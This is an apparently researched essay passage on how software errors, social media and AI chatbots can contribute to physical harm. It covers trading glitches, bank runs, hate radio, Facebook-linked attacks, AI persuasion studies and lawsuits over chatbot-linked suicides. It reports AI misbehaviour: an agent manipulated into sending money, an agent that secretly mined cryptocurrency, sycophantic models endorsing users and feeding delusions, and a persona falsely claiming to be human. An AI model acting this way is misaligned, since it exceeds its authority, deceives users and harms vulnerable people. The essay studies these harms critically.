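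The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and in July 2013 its parent company combined with another trading firm. Much of Knight's money presumably went to traders on the other side of its mistaken trades. The SEC notes that some participants got better prices than they otherwise would have, and others got worse ones. The health effects of such an error are hard to determine because it makes some people richer.

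### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Software can also speed up a financial loss even when every program is working properly and the news is true. Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of many US technology start-ups, and by early 2023 it had lost heavily on its bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, the largest bank run in history according to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023). The bank collapsed on 10 March.

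*The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023) describes how investors discussed the bank on Twitter in growing numbers before the run. Many of SVB's customers belonged to one business community, followed the same people online, and could move their money without queuing at a branch. This made a run easier to coordinate than economists used to think.

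*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compared banks by their exposure to Twitter before the run, using about 5.4 million tweets about publicly traded banks (Fortune, 2023). During the run, the highly exposed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value than other banks. Exposure to Twitter was also associated with larger withdrawals at banks that already had the usual risk factors for a run.

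How much people discussed a bank mattered more than what they said about it. Banks' share prices tended to fall after several hours of heavy discussion, especially when users retweeted the posts widely, but negative posts did not add to the risk of a run. A depositor who sees everyone discussing a bank may fear that others will withdraw their money, even if most of the posts say the bank is safe. If so, a bank that publicly denies a rumour might hasten a run.

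Measuring exposure beforehand helps rule out that people were only tweeting about banks already in trouble that week. Other differences between banks with and without online followings could still explain the result, though the researchers checked many of them. Twitter probably made the run faster, giving the authorities less time to act, but it did not cause SVB's losses on its bonds.

Two days after SVB collapsed, the US government guaranteed all of its deposits, so the start-ups that banked there could keep paying their staff. The guarantee did not cover shareholders.

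### AI agents with money of their own

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed simple rules with other people's money. Some AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks, now hold money in accounts they can use without anyone's approval. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes several mishaps. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send somebody a $100 tip in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send about $100,000. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

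These are small sums beside Knight's $460 million, and people send money to the wrong address too. Marino and Juels are more worried that nobody can undo such payments. Exchanges were able to cancel 20,000 trades in 2010 because they had authority over the firms on both sides. Most cryptocurrencies have no such authority, and their records do not give owners' real names. An agent can also set up a smart contract, a program stored on the currency's network that generally keeps running even if its creator wants to stop it. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme, whose victims might have nobody to sue.

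That scenario is hypothetical, and there are some ways to restrict the money. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can check customers' identities, and some issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them. Marino and Juels reply that users can choose exchanges with lax checks. An agent's money would matter more for physical safety if the agent could pay people with it.

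In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and make the same trades in a crisis, which would deepen it. It also warned that a model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it. However, a more capable program might have detected during the 2010 flash crash that it was selling into a market with hardly any buyers. AI could make such crude errors rarer, but if many firms depend on the same few models, it could also make the remaining crashes worse.

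### Hospital admissions and road deaths after a bad day

People can become ill on the same day that share prices fall. Engelberg and Parsons (2016), in *Worrying about the Stock Market*, examined the records of every hospital in California from 1983 to 2011 and found that admissions rose when prices fell, particularly for conditions such as anxiety, panic disorder and major depression. In a 2013 version of the study, they estimated that a fall of about 1.5 per cent raised admissions by 0.26 per cent over the next two days. California's hospitals admitted about 11,700 people a day, so this is about 30 extra patients.

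Most of the increase in psychological cases came on the same day that share prices fell. A fall in share prices is unlikely to leave people without money for food or medicine within a day, so worry is a more likely explanation than poverty. On 19 October 1987, when US share prices fell by more than a fifth, hospital admissions rose by over 5 per cent. Prices regained about half of their losses the next day, but admissions did not drop below normal to offset the earlier rise.

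A similar study, *When the market drives you crazy* (Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2018), compared daily share prices with every fatal car accident in the United States from 1990 to 2015. It measured each day's price change in standard deviations, based on how much prices had typically moved over the previous year. In the published version (2020), a fall of one standard deviation was associated with 0.6 per cent more fatal accidents after the market opened. The 2018 version estimated 0.5 per cent, or about one extra fatal accident for every four such days.

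Several checks make it fairly convincing that falling share prices affect some drivers, rather than some other bad news upsetting both investors and drivers. The researchers found no link with accidents in the hours before the market opened, or with accidents in which everyone was 25 or younger, an age at which few people own shares. The link was also absent in the poorest third of areas and strong in the richest third. However, the police reports do not show whether any of the drivers owned shares.

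Both studies include 6 May 2010, but neither can show what the Flash Crash did to anyone's health. They use the change in prices over the whole day, which was a fall of about 3 per cent, and most of that had happened before the large sale began. Somebody who checked a retirement account at 2:46 that afternoon might have had a much worse shock than the closing price suggests, but might hardly have noticed the fall if they had waited until dinner time.

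It's also uncertain whether people react to a fall caused by a software fault as they do to an ordinary fall, which usually comes with bad news about the economy. Investors might worry less once they hear that a computer caused it. But Engelberg and Parsons found that a large fall had about twice the effect when markets had been calm, and a fall caused by an unexpected software fault would often be a similar surprise.

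### Losses that last

Longer-lasting losses appear to do much more harm. Schwandt (2018), in *Wealth Shocks and Health Outcomes*, studied US retirees with an average age of 75, using a survey that interviewed the same people about every two years between 1998 and 2011. Comparing people who had lost money with people who had not would have been misleading, because illness is expensive and can itself make people poorer. Schwandt therefore calculated how much each person would have gained or lost from the stock market alone:

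**wealth shock = share of lifetime wealth held in stocks × percentage change in the S&P 500**

A retiree with 20 per cent of their lifetime wealth in stocks would lose 10 per cent of their lifetime wealth if the index fell by half. People who own more stocks also tend to be richer and better educated, so Schwandt compared people with the same share of their wealth in stocks at different points in the market's rise and fall. They had chosen how much to invest but could not have predicted whether the market would boom or crash before the next interview.

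Of every 100 retirees who lost 10 per cent of their remaining lifetime wealth, 13 died within two years instead of the usual 12. Two or three developed an additional health condition. The effect was strongest for high blood pressure, weaker for heart disease, and absent for arthritis, diabetes and lung disease, which usually take longer to develop. This pattern suggests that stress was the cause. Lack of money is a less likely explanation, because retirees who own stocks can mostly still afford the basics after a loss, and Medicare covers much of their treatment.

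By Schwandt's estimate, the harm a crash does to health depends heavily on how quickly prices recover. In the Flash Crash, most share prices recovered before the end of the afternoon, so there was no lasting loss for the estimate to apply to. If prices had fallen permanently by 5 per cent, a retiree with a fifth of lifetime wealth in stocks would have lost 1 per cent of that wealth. If smaller losses do proportionately less harm, as Schwandt's method assumes, about one in every 1,000 such retirees would have died within two years because of the crash, which could be a great many people across the whole country.

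Losing a job can be worse for health than losing savings. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter studied men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. They compared deaths up to 2006 among men who left between 1980 and 1986, when their firm was shrinking by at least 30 per cent, with deaths among similar men who had not lost their jobs in this way. The death rate among the men who lost their jobs was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after the loss, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher 20 years later. If that increase continued, it would shorten the life of a man who lost his job at 40 by 1.0 to 1.5 years.

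Firms might have laid off their least healthy workers first. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting deaths among those who stayed as well as those who left, and got consistent results. The men had lost unusually secure jobs in a severe recession, in a country where losing a job often meant losing health insurance, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Studies in Norway and Sweden also found more deaths after job losses, while one in Finland did not.

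Even a doubled death rate means few deaths in a group of mostly middle-aged people. In an invented example, a trading error bankrupts a firm with 1,000 long-serving employees, four of whom would normally die in a year. If their death rate rose by 50 to 100 per cent, two to four more would die that year. Nobody could distinguish that increase from chance by looking at that firm alone.

### Why death rates often fall in recessions

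Evidence from rich countries often points to fewer deaths in recessions, even if losing money and losing jobs both raise the risk of death. In a survey of more than 300 experts, however, half expected the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 to have raised the US death rate, and only 27 per cent expected it to have lowered it.

The best-known early evidence came from *Are Recessions Good For Your Health?* (Ruhm 1996; final version 2000), which followed unemployment and deaths in the US states from 1972 to 1991. According to the summary of its main result in Ruhm (2003), when a state's unemployment rate fell by one percentage point, its death rate rose by 0.5 per cent and deaths in motor vehicles rose by 3 per cent. Suicide was an important exception. The link between unemployment and lower death rates seemed to weaken in later decades.

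Higher unemployment was again accompanied by lower death rates in the Great Recession. *Lives Versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared local US areas that the recession had hit more or less severely. For each percentage point that unemployment rose in an area between 2007 and 2009, its death rate fell by 0.5 per cent. The national rise of 4.6 points implies a 2.3 per cent fall in the death rate, which lasted at least ten years. Suicides also fell, unlike in Ruhm's earlier data.

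About three-quarters of the people whose deaths the recession prevented or delayed were 65 or over, and most people that age had no job to lose. Cleaner air seems to be an important reason deaths fell. When factories and traffic slow down, pollution falls for everyone nearby, and Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that this explains at least a fifth of the decline and possibly all of it.

These results are compatible with the Pennsylvania study because most people in a recession keep their jobs or never had one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people die each year in a city, including ten from a group of workers who are about to be laid off. If the recession doubles deaths in this group, ten more people die. If cleaner air cuts all other deaths by 3 per cent, about 30 fewer people die. The city's death rate falls by about 2 per cent, even though the rate among the laid-off workers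 has doubled.

Finkelstein and colleagues' study of the Great Recession is also compatible with Schwandt's results. They compared areas within one country, and they point out that this method cannot detect effects that were the same everywhere, such as deaths caused by the national stock market collapse. Their estimate could be right about local unemployment and still leave out many deaths among shareholders.

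This evidence is only partly reassuring. A trading fault that makes people poorer without slowing the economy causes stress but doesn't reduce air pollution. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years, which found lower death rates in small recessions but higher ones in large recessions. In poor countries, a loss of income can mean less food and medicine. Schwandt cites research that found harm to the physical health of poor pensioners in Russia and South Africa. A worldwide crash might therefore do the most harm in poor countries whose people owned none of the shares that fell.

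### Tracing a crash to a death

None of the studies cited here traces a death to a market crash or bank run that software helped cause. The closest cases are the suicides linked to false debts from Horizon and Robodebt, where a program's error affected identifiable people without involving a market.

Any physical harm from a brief market crash would be almost impossible to trace. In the study by Giulietti and colleagues, the United States averaged 53 fatal car accidents per trading day, and the number typically varied by about 14. If the Flash Crash led to one more fatal accident, nobody could detect it in the total. The researchers could detect the effect of falling prices only because they had 6,550 days to compare, and there have been far too few software-caused market crashes to study in the same way.

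A lasting loss would be easier to study if it affected only some people. If a faulty program wiped out the savings of one broker's customers, researchers could compare their death rate over several years with that of another broker's customers. Most of the safeguards that worked in these cases kept losses from lasting or spreading. The trading pause helped prices recover within minutes, the cancelled trades spared many small investors, and the guarantee of SVB's deposits prevented thousands of missed pay cheques after the bank failed. An irreversible cryptocurrency payment has no comparable protection. Neither does an investor who panics and sells during the few minutes when the price is wrong, unless the price is so far off that the exchange cancels the trade.

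## Messages that move crowds to act

A message can contain a request to sign a petition, drink a remedy or attack a neighbour. Software writes some of these messages and determines who sees many others, but any physical harm depends on what the readers do next. A fall in share prices, by contrast, can make people ill without anyone asking them to act.

A message usually has to get through four steps. Somebody has to see it, believe it, decide to act and then carry out the act:

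**chance of an act = P(sees it) × P(believes it | sees it) × P(decides to act | believes it) × P(acts | decides to)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false rumour is aimed at a million people. One in ten sees it, one in five of those believes it, one believer in 100 decides to attack somebody, and one in 20 of those goes through with it. That makes ten attackers. This calculation leaves out people who skip a step, such as those who already believed the rumour or who join an attack because they are afraid to refuse.

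Researchers can easily study how messages affect beliefs by showing people an argument and asking their opinion before and after, so there is plenty of evidence on this. Evidence about physical acts is much more limited, and nobody can ethically assign people at random to hear calls for murder. Studies of violence therefore rely on chance differences in who hears a message, such as when a hill blocks a radio signal.

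### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The country's most popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure the broadcasts' effect, and it used the fact that hills stood between the station's two transmitters and some villages but not others.

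The study covers 1,065 villages. It compares villages in the same district and adjusts for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception depend largely on where the hills are. It measures violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 510,000 nationwide. Villages with full reception had 62 to 69 per cent more people prosecuted than villages with none. Few villages had full reception, however, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total, to the station.

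The broadcasts accounted for an estimated 29 per cent of militia participation but only 6.5 per cent of participation by other civilians. Most of the extra militia violence was due to reception in neighbouring villages, which fits perpetrators' accounts of local leaders travelling from place to place to recruit. Reception of the other national station, which broadcast much less extreme material, had no detectable effect.

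These figures are for perpetrators, not victims. If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, the station caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative.

A radio signal in a village does not show that anyone there was listening. Danning (2018) raised this objection in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* while working for a US free-speech organisation. But people in the region carried radios to the fields and listened in bars. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell the neighbours what he had heard. Danning also tested whether data on radio reception helped a statistical model predict which of two villages had more perpetrators. The model was right 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 per cent without it.

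The first objection may not weaken the estimate much. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the two kinds of village would differ less, and the measured effect would usually be too small. The prediction test is harder to dismiss. A real effect could still fail it, because a typical difference in reception changed participation by only 12 or 13 per cent and villages differed in many other ways, but it is a good reason not to treat 51,000 as a precise count.

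The political scientist Scott Straus disputes that radio drove the whole Rwandan genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that killing began early in some areas that the radio station RTLM probably did not reach. The international court that convicted RTLM's founders listed about ten cases in which attacks followed broadcasts of particular names or places. Even 200 such cases would be a small share of the killing. Most of the 210 perpetrators Straus interviewed joined after local people approached them in person. In a later chapter, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), Straus still accepted that radio had some "marginal and conditional effects".

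The two positions are closer than they seem. A factor that accounts for a tenth of the participation in the genocide is only a marginal part of the explanation, but it still accounts for tens of thousands of participants.

Some listeners may have acted without believing the propaganda, because the broadcasts changed what they expected to happen to them. The broadcasts made it clear that the government would not punish killers or looters, and would treat Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. That threat was credible because militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide.

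### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Germany took in around a million refugees in 2015 and 2016, and campaigners recorded 3,335 incidents against them between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds were damage to refugees' homes and other property, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) compared these incidents with activity on the Facebook page of the AfD, a party opposed to immigration. In weeks when the page had many posts about refugees, attacks rose most in towns where a large share of people used the page.

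Something else, such as a television news item that angered the same towns, might have caused both the posts and the attacks. To test this, the researchers looked at weeks when Facebook failed across Germany and at towns that had lost their internet connection. During these outages, the link between posts and attacks disappeared. The link was weaker in weeks when a football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election dominated the news.

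About nine of the 111 weeks had a major Facebook outage, and Germany would normally have had some 270 incidents in nine weeks. The local internet failures are weaker evidence than they first appear, because they affected only a few hundred combinations of town and week, which at the average rate would contain two or three incidents. The 2019 draft of *Fanning the Flames of Hate* said in its abstract that outages "fully undo" the correlation. Müller and Schwarz (2020) left that phrase out of the abstract of a later version, though they still relied on outages to argue that Facebook was a cause.

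A German law passed in 2017 provides further evidence. It threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to delete plainly illegal content. According to *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022), the law reduced attacks on refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Two of the three researchers also wrote the earlier study, so this evidence is not fully independent, but it comes from a different event.

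### What investigators concluded about Myanmar

From August 2017, Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. People had spread hatred of the Rohingya for years on Facebook, which for most users in Myanmar was the internet. In March 2018 the head of a UN fact-finding mission told reporters that social media had played a "determining role". The mission was more careful in its report later that year, calling the role of social media significant and Facebook's response slow and ineffective. It asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

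In November 2018, Facebook published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The reviewers concluded that people had used the platform to spread hate and incite violence, but that nobody fully understood the relationship between posts and physical harm. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this use.

Neither investigation could compare similar places with and without Facebook, so there is no estimate comparable to those for Rwanda and Germany. The army's worst attacks were military operations, in which soldiers had orders and did not need Facebook posts to identify targets. Facebook's software determined which posts users saw first, and the company's contribution is easier to see when a crowd formed. In July 2014, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook in the city of Mandalay, and two men died in the rioting that followed.

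### A false alarm and a false cure

People will act on a message they think will protect them, even if they feel no hatred. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official warning that a ballistic missile was approaching and that this was not a drill. A worker at the state's emergency agency had apparently mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The agency sent a correction to phones 38 minutes later.

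In the meantime people hid in bathrooms, stopped their cars in road tunnels and rang their families to say goodbye. Some lowered children into storm drains. Many others tried to find out whether the warning was true. One man had a heart attack soon after his farewell calls, survived and sued the state. Nobody has firmly linked a death to the alert. Psychologists who analysed tweets from Hawaii found that anxious language rose sharply, and that it took nearly two days to settle among users who had been calmest beforehand.

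The alert got through the first three steps unusually easily because it arrived on almost every phone, from the official source, at a time of tension with North Korea. It led to few injuries partly because it told people to take shelter, which is fairly safe.

Early in the coronavirus pandemic, rumours spread on social media in Iran that drinking alcohol could prevent or cure the infection. Alcoholic drinks are illegal there for most people, and some bootleggers sold methanol, an industrial alcohol that can blind or kill. Iran's coroner's office counted 728 deaths from alcohol poisoning between 20 February and 7 April 2020, compared with 66 in the whole previous year.

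An elevenfold rise in under seven weeks is hard to explain without the rumour, though the rumour did not cause all of it. Some of the victims just wanted a drink, and a shortage of safe alcohol may have put more methanol on the market. Those who believed the rumour thought they were protecting themselves and harmed no one else, so they had none of the fear of punishment or disgust at violence that stops most people from attacking someone.

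### What AI can persuade people to do

None of these cases depended on a program that could argue back, but AI models can, and they do it better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to.

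The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Models limited to the debaters' length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the change had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

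The fourth experiment measured an act, donating to the charity Save the Children. Participants could give it any part of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI model by about 21p. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on giving.

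*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

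That result matters for violence because it suggests that a program could get people to act without changing their minds. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is legal, takes a few seconds and makes most people feel good. An attacker risks prison or injury, has to overcome a reluctance to hurt people, and often needs a weapon or companions. The donation result shows that AI persuasion can get people to act when acting is easy, but it gives no usable estimate for harder acts such as violence.

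Even a larger version of the same experiment could easily miss a rare effect. If a conversation made one person in 10,000 violent, a study with 3,000 participants would probably include no such person, but a program talking to ten million people would make about a thousand of them violent.

All of these participants had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of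 these also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. A single open conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points.

The covert version did poorly on the first two steps, being seen and being believed. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who saw the argument usually got only a sentence or two, and its estimated effect on their opinions was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Users in this group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

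The instruction was deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to argue more forcefully. Velez and colleagues reply that forceful arguments are easier to detect. Their result is good evidence against quiet mass persuasion by a general-purpose assistant, but it is much less relevant to people who seek out long conversations about a grievance, as in some of the private chatbot exchanges that have ended in deaths.

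### Whether violence needs hostility and organisation

Many researchers doubt that persuasion creates violence where there was no hostility before. Danning reviews evidence that anti-Semitic radio in Nazi Germany led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but to fewer where there had been little. Danning also cites evidence that the spread of broadband in the United States raised racial hate crime only in areas with more racism. Müller and Schwarz similarly write that social media does not cause attacks in Germany "out of thin air".

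This is convincing about where a message works, but only moderately reassuring about how much harm it does. Most large countries already have many hostile people, almost none of whom ever attack anyone. If a message moves a few of them to act, it is a contributing cause in the same sense as a faulty program that delays treatment for patients who were already ill.

Organisation seems to matter most for the scale of the violence. One person can set fire to a refugee hostel, and the German incidents needed no militia. In Rwanda, the station's effect was proportionately more than four times as large among militias as among other civilians, and it spread between villages only through the militias. A program that messages a million strangers has no such network unless it finds or builds one.

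Fear can sometimes move a crowd to violence without a long-running feud or a militia to lead it. In 2018, WhatsApp messages warned people across India about gangs of child kidnappers. On 1 July a crowd in Rainpada, a village in the west of the country, beat five travelling men to death. Distrust of outsiders probably made the rumour easier to believe, but the villagers had no such feud with these men and no militia. They seem to have thought they were protecting their children, much as parents in Hawaii did.

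Later that month WhatsApp announced that it would limit users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. The limit slows a rumour before many people have seen it, and nobody has to decide whether the message is true. It does not slow a false warning from an official source, which reaches everybody at once.

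## Chatbots, suicide and violence

Other people cannot contradict what a chatbot tells someone in a private conversation, because they do not see it. Since 2024, families have sued chatbot companies over suicides and killings that followed long conversations of this kind. In the best-known cases, judges have decided whether the families may sue, but not whether a chatbot caused a death.

### How a private conversation can strengthen an idea

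A chatbot produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are watching him, and the chatbot answers that his suspicion makes sense. That answer is now part of the text, so later replies tend to build on it. The man may mistake the agreement for an independent opinion, although the idea was his own. A friend would probably express doubt, end the conversation to go to bed, or call the man's sister.

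Many chatbots also keep notes about a user between conversations, so the suspicion can carry over into a new chat as background. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some experts think long conversations and memory encourage people to form emotional bonds with the software. Garcia (2025), whose son's death led to the first of the lawsuits, told the US Senate that chatbot memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

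The chatbot in the covert persuasion experiment had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, whereas a user with a delusion or a plan raises the subject unprompted and may return to it every night. This makes it much easier for a message to be seen and believed, though the user still has to decide to act and then do so.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also preferred the flattering model, which gives companies a reason not to reduce the flattery. The experiments dealt with ordinary quarrels, however, and flattery may affect people with delusions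 differently.

Encouraging a patient's delusion as an experiment would be unethical, so researchers have mostly used simulated users to test how chatbots respond to delusions. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues put eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion grew over 12 messages. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and they offered safety advice in only about a third of the replies that called for it. They did worse when the user hinted at a dangerous plan than when the user stated it openly. These results are good evidence of what chatbots write, but they can't show what a real reader would do next.

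OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, acknowledges that ChatGPT may respond properly when somebody first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI has since tested safety summaries, which are meant to help the model detect danger that becomes clear only over several messages. Memory can therefore also protect a user if the software tracks warning signs as well as the user's grievance.

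### What the main cases have established

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after his 14th birthday. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and his conversations with one based on *Game of Thrones* became sexual. He died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the app was designed to manipulate users like him and that his mental health declined badly soon after he started using it.

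In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she made no finding about why Setzer died.

In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and those of four other families (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

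Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. It told the court that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if it did, that would not disprove the parents' claim, because a chatbot can repeatedly urge someone to seek help and still write something that makes matters worse.

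In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine's case with 12 others against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). This put the preparation for trial in one court but did not settle any facts. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court in Raine's case had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. In October 2026 lawyers were still filing new cases that they expected to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

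One of the coordinated cases concerns Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. Her estate alleges that over several months ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and validated his belief that she was a threat to him. Edelson (2026), the law firm that brought the case, describes it as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide. Some of the evidence is public because Soelberg had posted videos of many of his ChatGPT conversations online.

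Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal case over his suicide. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that case or put it on hold because of the state case, and in April 2026 a judge refused in a procedural ruling, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If both estates are right, ChatGPT contributed to two deaths in the same house, including that of a person who had not chosen to use it.

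In the fourth case, which comes from news reporting, Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man from New Jersey, fell in March 2025 while hurrying to catch a train to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta. He died of his injuries. *Love, lies, and AI* (Reuters, 2025) reports that the persona had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and had given him an address. His family shared the transcripts, so there is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. Meta declined to comment on the death (RNZ, 2025). Wongbandue would not have been hurrying to that train without the invitation, but an invitation is not normally dangerous, and the harm also depended on his confusion and an accidental fall.

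More recent lawsuits concern planned violence. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing over a school shooting in February 2026. According to Edelson's *Artificial Intelligence*, the families allege that about a dozen OpenAI employees saw an imminent risk in the shooter's messages months before the shooting, that managers overruled them, and that the company closed the account without telling the police. They say the shooter then opened another account.

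These deaths are easier to investigate than a death after a delayed blood test because chat logs can record every message. But the logs cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot. As with the suicides linked to Horizon, investigators therefore do not know how much the software contributed.

### What OpenAI's 0.15 per cent can show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gives the number of weekly users as more than 800 million:

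**800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week**

OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. When so few users are planning suicide, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. If 800,000 users were planning suicide, a detector that found 90 per cent of them would flag 720,000. If it also wrongly flagged six in every 10,000 other users, it would add about 480,000 people. The total would match OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million, but 40 per cent of those flagged would not be planning suicide and might instead be writing a novel or worrying about a friend.

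Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT changed the number of people planning suicide. OpenAI would report the same 0.15 per cent, or 1.2 million people, in each of three cases. If the same people would have been planning suicide without ChatGPT, they were only telling it about their distress. If only 1 million would have been, ChatGPT caused 200,000 cases, and if 1.4 million would have been, it prevented 200,000.

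Deaths present the same problem. Worldwide, about nine people per 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it in their last days. A few dozen deaths after conversations with ChatGPT are therefore no more than would be expected by coincidence, so the case for a causal link has to rest on what the chatbot wrote.

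OpenAI can take little reassurance from the same arithmetic. A chatbot that raised the number of suicides by 1 per cent would cause 720 deaths a year, an increase too small to notice in the total. If it also prevented 1,000 suicides, the overall rate would fall despite the 720 deaths it caused.

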